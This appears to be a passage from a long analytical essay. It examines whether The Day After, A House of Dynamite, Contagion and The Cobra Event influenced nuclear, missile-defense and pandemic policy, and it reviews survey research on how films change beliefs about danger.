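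Wittner's most useful witness is Jack Matlock, who drafted the speech. Matlock recalled that when he joined the National Security Council staff some months earlier, colleagues told him that "the president's decided it's time to negotiate with the Soviets". Wittner doesn't say when they told him this, but if it was before October 10, Reagan had made the decision before he saw *The Day After*, and the film can't explain it.

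One can doubt Meyer without choosing between Lettow and Wittner. Reagan could have wanted abolition for decades and still needed pressure from voters and allies to act on it, and the film could have added to that pressure. Richard Wirthlin, who drafted Reagan's re-election plan, recalled that the public's fear of nuclear war was still "a huge vulnerability" for the president in 1984. But the fear and the protests dated from 1981 and 1982, and Reagan's aides had been organizing a campaign against the freeze movement well before ABC broadcast the film.

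Fischer's explanation has a different weakness. Four alarming events happened within twelve weeks, so no one can separate the film's effect from that of the other three. The film is also the only one of the four about which Reagan left a note that points toward more deterrence. Even Craig, whose subtitle claims that *The Day After* helped to end the Cold War, writes that nobody would claim it "singularly changed the President's mind". The film most plausibly made a danger that Reagan already believed in feel more urgent. A memo or diary entry from that winter in which he or Shultz gave the film as a reason to soften American policy would be very strong evidence that it influenced policy, but neither of Reagan's two diary entries about the film gives that reason.

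The film's link to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is weaker still. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty, which eliminated a whole class of missiles, in December 1987. Reagan had proposed its central idea, that neither side have such missiles, in November 1981, before the film was made. The deal became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that it depend on limits to American missile defense. Wilson credits the ambition of Reagan and Gorbachev and the bureaucratic skill of the negotiator Paul Nitze. Soviet viewers didn't see *The Day After* until 1987, and Lauder considers that broadcast as much a result of the changes in Moscow as a cause of them.

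### The telegram

A popular story would settle whether *The Day After* influenced Reagan, if it were true. In the story, Reagan sent Meyer a telegram after his negotiations with Gorbachev, telling him that his movie had played a part.

Meyer reportedly said in a 2010 interview that the telegram was a myth, and that the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written to him. His essay on the film rests its case on Reagan's diary and the treaty, and doesn't mention a telegram, although a thank-you note from the president would have strengthened that case. He also mistakenly writes that Reagan signed the treaty in Iceland. The Iceland summit of October 1986 ended without an agreement, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington fourteen months later. In an interview for The Outline's *World Dispatch*, Meyer said he had heard about Reagan's reaction from Edmund Morris, the president's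 biographer.

The Bulwark gives another version of Reagan's thanks, reporting that he acknowledged in his autobiography that the film put him on the path to cooperation with Gorbachev. This claim probably comes from the passage about the war plan and the ABC movie. Reagan recalls the film there, but he doesn't credit it with a treaty.

As late as 2023, Meyer told *The Hollywood Reporter* that *The Day After* "may have indeed helped prevent a nuclear war", according to Far Out. He had originally hoped the film would stop Reagan from winning re-election, according to Lawfare's *The Chatter Podcast*. Reagan was re-elected a year after the broadcast, carrying 49 states.

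### The memo about A House of Dynamite

In *A House of Dynamite*, an unknown attacker launches a missile. The military fires two interceptors at it from the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system, a real network of 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, and both fail. The secretary of defense is furious to learn that $50 billion bought only about even odds of success. Clark (2025), in *Asked why we need Golden Dome, the man in charge points to a Hollywood film*, notes that the director, Kathryn Bigelow, and the writer, Noah Oppenheim, wanted to show that missile defenses can fail.

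The Missile Defense Agency, which is responsible for the interceptors, wrote an internal memo about *A House of Dynamite* on October 16, 2025, eight days before the film reached Netflix. The Japan Times reports that the memo was meant to ensure that the agency's leaders were "not 'surprised' by the topic" if it came up in meetings. The memo is proof that the film got officials' attention, and no proof of this kind exists for *WarGames*. It also shows how defensive that attention can be. The interceptors fail in the film, so the agency had little choice but to dispute it. The memo argued that the story was inaccurate because today's interceptors "have displayed a 100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade".

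Laura Grego, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, which has long criticized the system, replied within days of the press reports. Grego (2025), in *A House of Dynamite Gets It Right*, points out that the agency had carried out only three such tests in the past decade. There had been 20 over 25 years, and about half failed. The exact number of failures depends on who is counting. In 2006, for example, an interceptor struck its target a glancing blow without destroying it, which the agency called a hit and the Pentagon's own testing office called "no kill".

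Three successes in a row are weak evidence of a reliable system. A report by the American Physical Society, which Grego helped to write, put the success rate over all 20 tests at 55 percent. If that were the true rate and each test were independent, three straight hits would happen about one time in six. On the same assumptions, two interceptors would both miss, as they do in the film, about one time in five. The newer interceptors may be better, but three tests are too few to establish by how much.

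Grego's larger complaint is that all the tests were easy, because none included the decoys and other countermeasures that a real attacker would probably use. The attack in the film is also easy, with one missile and no decoys, so she thinks it gives the defense an unusually good chance. She told a television interviewer that the movie was right and the Pentagon wrong, but she also thinks that whether the interceptors hit or miss in a film is the wrong question.

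On October 30, 2025, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, calling *A House of Dynamite* accurate and accusing the department of "mischaracterizing the test results" (Markey 2025). He asked for the full test record, the data behind the claim of 100 percent accuracy, and the plans for testing over the next five years. Markey had wanted arms control for decades and sponsored the freeze resolution in the House in 1982, but the letter doesn't ask for arms control. He used the film for the narrower purpose of getting the department to show its evidence.

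Other critics did draw a lesson about arms control. Grego wanted the United States and Russia to resume negotiations and to keep to the limits of New START, their last treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, which was due to expire in February 2026. Manning, in *Don't Get the Wrong Takeaway from 'A House of Dynamite'*, suggested limiting the president's power to launch nuclear weapons alone and promising never to use them first.

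Manning, a colleague of Grego's, also worried that viewers would learn the opposite. When he described the plot to his sister, she asked, "Why don't we just spend more on missile defense?" He understood her reaction, since the film never explains why the interceptors fail. He feared the film would build support for Golden Dome, the much larger missile shield that President Trump had ordered in January 2025.

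### What the general said about Golden Dome

Manning's fear came true in December, at least among the people building the Golden Dome missile shield. The headline of Clark's article, first published by Ars Technica, suggests that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, gave the film as the reason the country needs it. He was speaking on a panel at the Reagan National Defense Forum in Simi Valley, California, on December 6, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Details Begin to Emerge*. The Reagan Foundation's transcript, *Defending the Homeland* (2025), shows a slightly different exchange, though the foundation warns that the transcript is not an authoritative record.

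The moderator, Kristin Fisher, began by asking who in the audience had seen the film, and returned to it several times. Guetlein mentioned it when she asked when taxpayers would learn more about Golden Dome, which he was barely allowed to discuss. He replied that he hoped to say more in the new year and thought the film was "a good place to start the dialogue". Regardless of how realistic it was, he said, it had opened a conversation about the need to "change the defense equation" and give the president more room to decide. When Fisher later asked each panelist directly why the country needed Golden Dome, Guetlein talked about Russia and China and did not mention the film.

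Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, cited the film in answering that question. He said it showed that a country can't limit itself to two choices, a defense with a very low chance of working or an all-out nuclear response. "That's why we need this," he concluded.

Meink, whose department includes the Space Force, had already taken another lesson from the film, the importance of space power. He told Fisher that the writers could keep the missile's origin a mystery only by removing the satellites that would have tracked it. He also said he had needed three attempts to finish the film because it felt too much like work.

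Within two months, one part of the Pentagon had disputed the film on the grounds that U.S. interceptors worked, and another had used it to argue that the country was exposed. "We don't have a lot of capability to protect and defend ourselves," Guetlein told the audience. Both positions could be true, since the existing system has too few interceptors to stop more than a handful of missiles and Golden Dome is supposed to handle far larger attacks. But an official who believed the memo would have had trouble using the film as Meink did. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican on the same panel, sided with the memo. She said that the movie was fiction and that current defenses were good, though she also supported Golden Dome.

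None of these people got their policy from the film. Trump had ordered the shield nine months before it came out, and Guetlein has made the same argument about the president's decisions without mentioning the film. In a written statement to the Senate, he promised that Golden Dome would "expand decision space" if deterrence failed. Critics of missile defense also used the film to support their position. In November, The Nation (2025) praised it for showing interceptors miss their target and argued that the real situation was far worse.

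### What the two stories had in common

Both episodes fit an idea that Overpeck borrows from the media scholar Celeste Condit. She argued that viewers can agree about what a program means and still judge it differently because of values they already hold. Nearly everyone who argued about *The Day After* accepted that a nuclear war would be unbearable. Freeze campaigners concluded that the superpowers should stop building weapons, Reagan that the United States needed a strong deterrent, and Hopkins that it needed missile defense as well. In 2025 Meink and Manning both took from *A House of Dynamite* that no president should have to make the choice it depicts, but one wanted more missile defense and the other wanted a better strategy.

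The films did make some positions harder to defend. After watching *The Day After*, Hopkins advised his own side to stop suggesting that a nuclear war was winnable or might not be so bad, as Jones had done in his remarks about shovels. The effect was small, since Reagan had already said in 1982 that a nuclear war could not be won. Similarly, anyone who wanted to claim in late 2025 that the existing interceptors were reliable first had to explain what was wrong with *A House of Dynamite*, a popular film.

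A film that every side can cite for its own case does little to help officials get money from Congress. In August 2026, eight months after he praised *A House of Dynamite* for starting a conversation, Guetlein warned that Golden Dome was in trouble. Defense One's *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reports that the White House had requested $17.5 billion for 2027, about 97 percent of it through a special budget procedure that Congress might not use.

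## Did Contagion and The Cobra Event improve preparation for epidemics?

Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* (2011) is about a pandemic of a new virus that passes from a bat to a pig to people and kills 25 to 30 percent of those infected. The epidemiologist Ian Lipkin, its scientific adviser, told BBC News that the filmmakers hoped it might prevent a real pandemic and spent a long time getting the details right. The film is a clear case of what Kirby calls the WarGames effect.

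Nine years later a British minister said he had learned from *Contagion*, but the decisions he credited to it came after a pandemic had begun. President Bill Clinton became worried about an engineered virus in 1998, when no such epidemic was under way, after reading Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*.

### What Matt Hancock took from the film

In early February 2021, a former adviser at Britain's health department told Sky News that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, "would keep referring to the end of the film" when the government was buying Covid vaccines. In the film, *Contagion*, scientists have a working vaccine but too few doses, so the authorities hold a lottery by date of birth. A man kidnaps a World Health Organization doctor to get doses for his village. According to ITV News' *Covid*, the adviser said Hancock knew from the start that there would be "an almighty global scramble"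 for any vaccine.

Hancock confirmed the story on the radio station LBC on February 3. Grafton-Green (2021) reports in *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him to global vaccine scramble* that Hancock had drawn two lessons from the film. The first was to order enough vaccine for every adult to have two doses. The second was to publish an order of priority early, because in the film "the moment of highest stress" comes after the scientists have done their work, when people argue about who gets vaccinated first. He told ITV the same day that he had insisted that vaccine made in Britain protect people in Britain first, according to PoliticsHome's *Matt Hancock Says 'Contagion' Film Helped Guide UK Coronavirus Vaccine Response*.

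He also told LBC that he wouldn't call the film his "primary source of advice". Some headlines lost this caveat.

Hancock and the adviser both spoke when the vaccine program was going well. More than nine million people in Britain had received a first dose, while the European Union was short of vaccine and had just threatened to restrict exports. People are more willing to explain how they foresaw a success once it has happened. Hancock didn't say in these interviews when he had watched *Contagion*, so the evidence that he saw it before ordering any vaccine comes from the adviser.

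Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, suggests another reason for caution. For most of 2020, he writes, Hancock was one of a handful of ministers who consistently expected a vaccine, and some colleagues found him absurdly optimistic. Bush argues that pointing this out in 2021 would have made the prime minister look bad, while a relatable story about a hit film let Hancock explain his decision without claiming to have understood the problem better than his boss. Bush doesn't say the story is untrue. His argument explains why Hancock was happy to confirm it, but not why a former adviser had already told it to Sky.

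### Did he overrule advice to buy 30 million doses?

VICE's *UK Health Secretary Says 'Contagion' Helped Convince Him to Buy 100m Vaccine Doses* repeated a report that Hancock had ordered 100 million doses of the Oxford vaccine, overruling officials who wanted 30 million. Evidence to the official pandemic inquiry partly supports this, but it also shows that people used the 30 million figure for three different things.

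Matt Hancock writes in his *Sixth Witness Statement* (2025) that AstraZeneca, which was making the vaccine Oxford University had designed, originally proposed enough for 30 million people. He insisted on 100 million doses, and the company readily agreed. Kate Bingham, a biotech investor, chaired the Vaccine Taskforce, which chose vaccines and negotiated the contracts. Her statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) says that AstraZeneca proposed to deliver 100 million doses in total, 30 million of them in September 2020. The Taskforce also thought that 30 million people were most at risk.

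Each person needed two doses, so protecting 30 million people would have taken 60 million doses. No one in either account of the deal recommends a total order of 30 million doses.

The two accounts also disagree about dates. Bingham says the outline agreement for 100 million doses was in place in April 2020, before she took the job in May. Hancock dates it to May 17. He and two other ministers, Alok Sharma and Steve Barclay, formally approved the purchase on June 19. Bingham says the government and AstraZeneca did not finalize the contract until late August.

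There seems to have been a real disagreement. Hancock writes that some members of the Taskforce saw no need for so many doses and wanted to order only enough for the most vulnerable. The briefing he received from officials for the June 19 meeting assumed that Britain would vaccinate 30 to 50 million people, which would take 60 to 100 million doses at two each. The order he wanted was at the top of that range. Bingham's evidence supports his account of the Taskforce's aims, because the goals she wrote that month were about protecting "high-priority populations".

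The argument came up again at a cabinet committee on September 22, when some participants wanted to vaccinate only the clinically vulnerable. Hancock had already rejected this, arguing that ending the pandemic meant stopping people from passing on the virus, and that the public wouldn't accept being left out. His decision is more accurately described as overruling an assumption about who needed a vaccine than as more than tripling an order.

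### How much of this came from the film

Hancock doesn't mention *Contagion* in his 67-page statement, and he gives other reasons for each decision. On April 9, 2020, he learned that only about 5 percent of people in a government survey appeared to have had the virus, which convinced him that the country would have to suppress it until a vaccine arrived. He considered the cost of vaccines tiny compared with the cost of lockdown.

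Later that month he refused to support a partnership between Oxford and the American company Merck. He feared that the United States would use its laws to claim the vaccine, and he wanted a contract that gave Britain the first doses. He writes that he was worried about "a scramble for vaccines", nearly the same phrase the adviser used.

The statement doesn't mention the film, but that is only weak evidence that the film had no influence, because a former minister giving evidence about a disaster had little to gain from bringing up a thriller. Still, the statement fully explains the orders without the film, and none of these accounts quotes a document from 2020 that names the film as a reason.

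The order of priority is a closer match. Britain already had an expert committee, the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation, to advise on who should receive vaccines. Hancock asked it for advice early, and it gave an interim answer on June 12. He dates publication to September 25, which fits what he told LBC. In November other ministers argued for a different order, and the education department wanted teachers first. The government kept to the committee's list, which put care home residents and staff first, then ranked others largely by age, oldest first.

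Officials would almost certainly have asked the committee for advice anyway, since giving it was the committee's job. If the film made a difference, it probably led Hancock to ask sooner and care more about publishing the answer. He easily recalled the end of *Contagion*, as the availability explanation would predict, and this helped him think about the next step while others were still arguing about whether a vaccine would work.

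Unlike the authorities at the end of *Contagion*, the Taskforce had to choose vaccines before knowing which would work. In May 2020 Bingham's team had about 190 candidates to consider, and she had heard an estimate that even one already in clinical trials had only a 15 percent chance of working. The team therefore bought several kinds. If seven vaccines each had a 15 percent chance and succeeded or failed independently, the chance of at least one working would be about two in three.

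This strategy explains why Britain had secured 407 million doses by February 2021, several times the number needed to give every adult two.

The scramble Hancock expected happened, and the Taskforce handled much of it. In July 2020 Pfizer and its partner BioNTech warned Bingham that the Trump administration planned to requisition all the available doses of their vaccine. Britain could protect its place only by agreeing legal terms within 24 hours, which two of her colleagues did. The British program began on December 8 with a dose of the Pfizer vaccine.

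Bingham stresses that ministers made the final decisions and committed the money, and Hancock was one of them. He had less to do with the science. A member of the Oxford vaccine team told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that the team had no regular contact with ministers. The witness recalled a Zoom call on April 19 in which Hancock offered to help the team get protective equipment, but the team had been designing the vaccine since January.

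### Nine years to prepare

Lipkin wanted the film to help before a pandemic, and there is little sign that it did. The British government published its main pandemic plan in 2011, the year *Contagion* came out, and that plan was for influenza. In July 2024 the inquiry's first report concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic and had let the plan go out of date.

The makers of *Contagion* based its virus partly on Nipah, a real virus that spreads from bats to pigs and people. The film was a better guide to Covid than the government's plan in that its virus was not influenza, though that virus was far deadlier than Covid. An official who took the film seriously in 2011 might have asked what Britain would do about a new virus with no vaccine.

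Bingham found "no apparent Government plan" for a vaccine response to Disease X, the World Health Organization's name for an unidentified future disease. When Hancock asked about the new virus in January 2020, the chief medical officer told him that Britain had stockpiles of influenza drugs but no vaccine against any coronavirus. Hancock had been health secretary for eighteen months by then and had approved updated plans for supplying influenza vaccine. He later told the inquiry that the country's pandemic plans were "not adequate" (BBC News, 2023).

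Officials had done some useful work to expand vaccine manufacturing before the pandemic. Counsel to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) described a manufacturing center in Oxfordshire that received £65 million of public money in 2018. In an emergency it was supposed to make one to three million doses within three months, but it was unfinished when the pandemic began. In October 2019 Hancock's department asked the Treasury for £200 million to bring more vaccine manufacturing to Britain, but an election delayed the budget until March 2020. Hancock doesn't connect the request with *Contagion*, and he says the department had learned a lot about medicine supplies that year from preparing to leave the European Union without a deal.

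The Covid vaccines themselves owed more to real epidemics than to the film. Bingham writes that scientists adapted vaccine designs they had developed against two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS. In January 2020 the deputy chief medical officer, Jonathan Van-Tam, told Hancock that an Oxford team working on Ebola could switch to the new disease.

American plans had similar weaknesses. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an influenza pandemic starting in China. A draft report on the exercise, described by *The New York Times* in March 2020, found that federal agencies had been short of money and confused about who was in charge. The United States had not fixed these problems by the start of 2020, despite the exercise's findings and the earlier release of *Contagion*.

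Even a real pandemic may not produce lasting preparation. Asked at the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) how well the Taskforce had met its goal of making Britain more resilient, Bingham answered, "Very modestly." She blamed a lack of leadership in government and said nobody in defense would wait for an invasion before deciding which weapons to buy. The Taskforce closed in September 2022, according to the UK Government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. The Oxfordshire center's owner had sold it to an American manufacturer that spring.

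### Clinton and The Cobra Event

Richard Preston was already known for *The Hot Zone* (1994), a nonfiction bestseller about Ebola, when he published *The Cobra Event* in late 1997. In the novel, a lone scientist engineers a virus from smallpox, a common cold virus and an insect virus, and releases it in New York. It destroys parts of the brain, and its victims chew their own flesh. Preston put factual accounts of the American, Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programs between chapters. These accounts informed readers, but they also made the invented virus seem more likely than the facts alone would have.

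Clinton had read *The Cobra Event* by the spring of 1998. Judith Miller and William Broad reported in *The New York Times* that year that the novel alarmed him enough to ask intelligence experts whether its plot was credible. He is also said to have recommended it to Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House. Accounts differ on when he read it, how worried he was and which officials he asked. As with Reagan and *WarGames*, the fact that the president asked is more reliable than the details.

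On April 10, 1998, Clinton and several cabinet members met outside experts at the White House to discuss biological weapons. The experts included Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist who had been warning governments about such weapons since around 1970, and Craig Venter, who was working on the human genome. The group then sent the president a report recommending stockpiles of vaccines and antibiotics for civilians.

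Clinton acted on this quickly. In a speech at the Naval Academy on May 22, he announced the government would create a stockpile, and he signed a new directive on terrorism, PDD-62, the same day. In June he asked Congress for an extra $294 million to defend against chemical and biological attacks. Congress provided $51 million to start the stockpile in 1999. That January, Clinton said he would request about $1.4 billion for chemical and biological defense in the following year's budget.

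### What was already under way

American officials had already been worrying about the subject for three years, so the novel may have been less important than this sequence makes it look. In March 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve gas, on the Tokyo subway, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Three months later Clinton signed an earlier directive on terrorism, PDD-39, which gave high priority to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. In 1996 Congress passed a law to train police, firefighters and medical workers in 120 cities to respond to such attacks.

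Other events kept the danger in the news. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological weapons. In November 1997, about when The Cobra Event came out, Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to threaten a city. The next month, the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax. In March 1998, federal officials held an exercise simulating a terrorist attack with an engineered cross between smallpox and Marburg virus, and found that they were badly prepared.

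The Tokyo attack and the work that followed it probably explain most of the increase in spending. A directive, a training program and a staff working on terrorism were in place before Clinton read *The Cobra Event*. The book's most plausible effects were to interest him in genetic engineering, which the sarin attack had not involved, and to make him want to hear from scientists as well as security officials. Those scientists then brought him the proposal for a civilian stockpile.

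Lederberg's role was much like Willis Ware's in the *WarGames* episode, except that Lederberg spoke directly to the president. The case for the novel's influence would be stronger if a memo from early 1998 gave the novel as the reason for the April meeting, and weaker if there were a draft stockpile plan from 1997.

### Did the novel point at the right danger?

Some public health specialists thought the new money was being spent on the wrong danger. In a 1999 article for the *American Journal of Public Health*, "Bioterrorism Initiatives: Public Health in Reverse?", Hillel Cohen, Robert Gould and Victor Sidel argued that preparing for an unlikely attack would divert money and attention from everyday diseases. They also objected to the growing influence of the military and the police over public health.

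The critics had a strong argument in the failure of Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks. The cult had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin before it turned to sarin. If a large organization couldn't make ordinary germs work, it was hard to believe that one man in an apartment could engineer a new virus. The choice of subject is what Bostrom's good-story bias would predict, because a lone attacker with a virus makes a better novel than a county health department short of money.

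Defenders of the spending replied that the same laboratories and disease surveillance would help in a natural outbreak. This was true of some of the spending. A better laboratory network can identify both influenza and anthrax, but a stockpiled anthrax vaccine protects only against anthrax.

The anthrax letters of 2001 made the critics' case harder to make. Someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators, killing five people, and health officials used antibiotics from the stockpile to treat people who might have been exposed. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army laboratory, although a National Academies panel found that the scientific evidence alone wasn't conclusive. A lone scientist would fit Preston's plot, but anthrax is an existing germ and doesn't spread from person to person.

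Congress increased spending on biological defense from hundreds of millions of dollars to several billion within about two years of the 2001 anthrax letters. By then the attack had much more influence than any novel. The national medical stockpile, now called the Strategic National Stockpile, grew with this spending.

The stockpile still existed when Covid arrived, so the response Clinton began had lasted more than twenty years. But it had not prepared the country well for a natural pandemic. Officials had handed out tens of millions of masks from the stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never fully replaced them. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that for most of the previous decade, the government had spent nearly half of the stockpile's annual budget on anthrax vaccine. Preston doesn't deserve much of the blame for these purchases, which came long after his book and owed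 more to the 2001 anthrax letters and to lobbying by the manufacturer. But they are an example of the problem critics had warned about in 1999.

### A story recalled in a crisis and one read before it

By late January 2020, Hancock's advisers had told him that as many as 820,000 people in Britain might die of Covid in a reasonable worst case, so he didn't need a film to make him pay attention. He used *Contagion* to predict what would happen after scientists found a vaccine. The experts around him could object to that prediction, and within a year he would know whether he was right about demand for the vaccine.

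Ordering too much vaccine would have done fairly little harm, because Britain could have given away the extra doses. Low demand was a real possibility, since research that July suggested that up to a fifth of people would refuse the vaccine. But nearly 88 percent of adults had taken a first dose by July 18, 2021.

Clinton read The Cobra Event when no epidemic was threatening the country. A president's attention is more useful at such a time, because there are years to build laboratories and make vaccines. It is also easier to misdirect, because there is no outbreak to show which danger is coming. If engineered viruses were the wrong priority, officials could fund defenses against them for years without finding out. Clinton sensibly asked experts whether the plot was realistic, but he asked them about biological weapons. He could equally well have asked which epidemic, natural or deliberate,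 the country was least ready for.

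## Do films change beliefs about danger when the change is measured?

*The Day After* got Americans thinking about nuclear war but did not change what most of them wanted their government to do about it. Dozens of research teams surveyed people around the time of the broadcast in November 1983. Their results are the largest body of evidence in psychologist Susan Fiske's 1986 review of more than 50 studies, *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*.

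*Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds, and *policy opinion* is what they want the government to do about it. A change in salience is enough to show that a film got an official's attention, but showing that it changed the official's policy requires more evidence.

### What The Day After changed

People told researchers that they spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the broadcast and were less likely to put it out of their minds. Two surveys, one by the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, found that people had also come to expect less food, fewer shelters and worse medical care after a war, and rated their own chances of survival lower. In Feldman and Sigelman's survey, less educated viewers were especially likely to think and worry more. The worry lasted at least two weeks, but after several weeks people were thinking about nuclear war less again.

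Fiske cites fourteen papers that looked for an effect of the broadcast on policy opinions, including views on arms control and defense spending, and none found one. The samples ranged from single classrooms to the whole country, and researchers questioned people anywhere from minutes to months afterward. A study of an earlier documentary, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, also found that viewers became more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war but did not change their minds about policy.

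One reason is that most Americans already supported a nuclear freeze, so the film had few people left to convert. That can't explain why opinions on defense spending didn't change, since Americans were far more divided about it. Fiske's broader explanation is that people get their policy opinions from the groups they belong to, their lifelong values and traumatic events, and rarely from the media. Researchers had been reaching similar conclusions since the 1940s. *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* summarizes their finding that propaganda reinforces people's preferences and seldom changes them.

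Fiske also argues that thinking more about an issue usually strengthens people's reactions in the direction they already leaned. This would fit Reagan, who came away from the film wanting a strong deterrent.

A small telephone survey in Knoxville, Tennessee, suggests that even the rise in salience had limits. Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults before the broadcast and 232 after it. Seeing the film made people more likely to name a nuclear issue as a main concern. But when asked to compare nuclear war with inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad, viewers rated it no more important than non-viewers did.

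The Knoxville survey included so few people that it could easily have missed a real effect. If half of each group held some opinion, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 12 percentage points. A finding of "no effect" from one survey this small is therefore weak evidence. The case that policy opinion didn't change depends on many teams finding the same thing, some of them with national samples.

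### Was it the film or the news?

William Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, separated the film's effect from that of other events that month by running random national telephone surveys just before and just after the broadcast, on the same evening. Hardly anything else could have changed people's minds in those few hours. They found no shift in views on nuclear war or armaments, but they did find a "rally-round-the-flag" effect that helped Reagan, the opposite of what the film's director had wanted.

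A survey on the same night can't detect a slower change. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed people two weeks before the broadcast and the same people again afterwards. They found substantial effects and complained that opinion polls had missed them by asking mainly about government policy. People thought more about nuclear war and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

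Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that publicity around the film contributed to its impact, which is plausible after weeks of argument about it on television and in newspapers. But other news could have had the same effect. On November 23, three days after the broadcast, Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. It is hard to separate the film's effect from that of the walkout using a survey with a gap of several weeks.

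The two designs may also partly explain a disagreement over the results. Fiske's review finds essentially no effect on how likely people thought a nuclear war was or on whether they felt able to influence the government. Schofield and Pavelchak report changes in both. Powell's master's thesis covers the film and the scientific warnings about nuclear winter that came out at the same time. Powell agrees with Fiske on the first point, finding that nuclear war seemed no more imminent to the public afterwards.

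For *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) gave questionnaires to 63 undergraduates before and after the film, and to 316 students who had not seen it. The viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons afterwards, while the non-viewers became more favorable toward nuclear warfare. Steyaert tentatively attributes the non-viewers' shift to the discussion around the film. Most other studies found no such shift, and it may be noise.

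In 1987 ABC broadcast *Amerika*, a miniseries about life in the United States under Soviet domination. Conservatives hoped it would alarm viewers as *The Day After* had alarmed the left, but it had as little effect on policy opinion as the earlier film. Adams polled people before the series and questioned them again afterwards. According to a column from the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC 1987), 45 percent thought military spending was too high before the series, and 42 percent of those who watched thought so afterwards. The share who thought it was too low stayed at 15 percent.

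### More concerned and less convinced

In the climate disaster film *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), a current that warms the North Atlantic shuts down and a new ice age arrives within days. For *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed people at a cinema in Norwich, England, in the week or so after the film opened. They filled in a questionnaire in the foyer just after buying tickets, and answered nearly the same questions on their way out. Of the 404 who started, 301 finished. The interviewers said they came from the local university and did not mention the climate research center behind the study, so that people wouldn't feel obliged to sound worried.

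Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a scale from 1 to 5. The rise is statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce one so large. To help judge whether it is also large enough to matter, the table below groups the study's figures for individual viewers, per 100 viewers.

| Change in concern | Viewers out of 100 | Points added or lost |
|---|---|---|
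| Up 2, 3 or 4 points | 4.4 | +10.5 |
| Up 1 point | 22.0 | +22.0 |
| No change | 61.4 | 0 |
| Down 1 point | 10.9 | −10.9 |
| Down 2 or 3 points | 1.4 | −3.1 |

About 26 viewers in 100 became more concerned, 12 became less concerned and the rest gave the same answer. These changes add up to a net gain of about 19 points per 100 viewers, which is the rise of 0.19 per viewer. Some of the changes come from people answering the same question slightly differently the second time. If those changes were equally likely to go up or down, the film itself changed the answers of roughly 14 viewers in 100, most of them by one point.

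Before the film, the standard deviation, the usual measure of how much viewers differed from one another, was 0.91. The rise was about a fifth of that, which psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

A small average change can conceal a few strong reactions. About four of the Norwich viewers went up by three or four points, although some of them may have ticked the wrong box. So few people barely affect the result of a public survey, but the stories about films and policy are about one person, such as a president, who might also react strongly.

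The study had no comparison group that saw a different film, but its questionnaire provided a rough substitute by asking about seven issues. Concern rose clearly for climate change, the loss of species and radioactive waste, but not significantly for terrorism, poverty, AIDS or genetically modified organisms. If people had simply given higher answers the second time, concern should have risen for all seven. The film seems to have made viewers more worried about the environment in general, including radioactive waste, which is unrelated to its plot.

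Viewers also became less convinced that they would experience climate change in their own lifetime. Their average rating of its likelihood fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on a scale from 1 (absolutely impossible) to 8 (absolutely certain). Lowe and colleagues think people took the extreme events in the film for science fiction. A month later, one viewer complained that he couldn't tell "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". After the film, cinemagoers in Germany also thought climate change less likely but were more willing to act on it.

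This is mild discrediting, and it happened alongside an increase in concern. If the survey had included only one of the two questions, the film would have looked like a success on the first or a failure on the second. An official might likewise leave a disaster film more worried about a danger but less inclined to believe the scientists' account of it.

### Viewers and non-viewers in America

American results for the same film look stronger. For *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow*, Leiserowitz (2004) ran one national survey a week before the release and another four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film. In a later article named after the film, Leiserowitz reports that 83 percent of viewers were concerned about global warming, against 72 percent of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to believe that warming could shut down the Gulf Stream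 or cause an ice age.

He had predicted this. His grant record on Grantome, a database of research funding, includes his hypothesis that the film would raise Americans' estimates of both the likelihood and the severity of climate change. The American survey supports the prediction about likelihood, but the Norwich survey goes against it.

Lowe and colleagues questioned the same people twice, whereas Leiserowitz compared people who chose to see the film with people who didn't. Those already worried about the climate might have been more likely to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz says the differences remained after he allowed for demographic and political factors, but people of the same age and party can still differ in how much they care about the climate. The gap of 11 percentage points is therefore probably an upper limit on how much the film raised concern among those who saw it.

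Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale". He reports that about 10 percent of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*. If the film caused the entire 11-point gap in concern about global warming between viewers and non-viewers, it raised the share of all Americans who were concerned by about 1.1 points. That is around three million people, but few politicians would notice a change that small in a poll.

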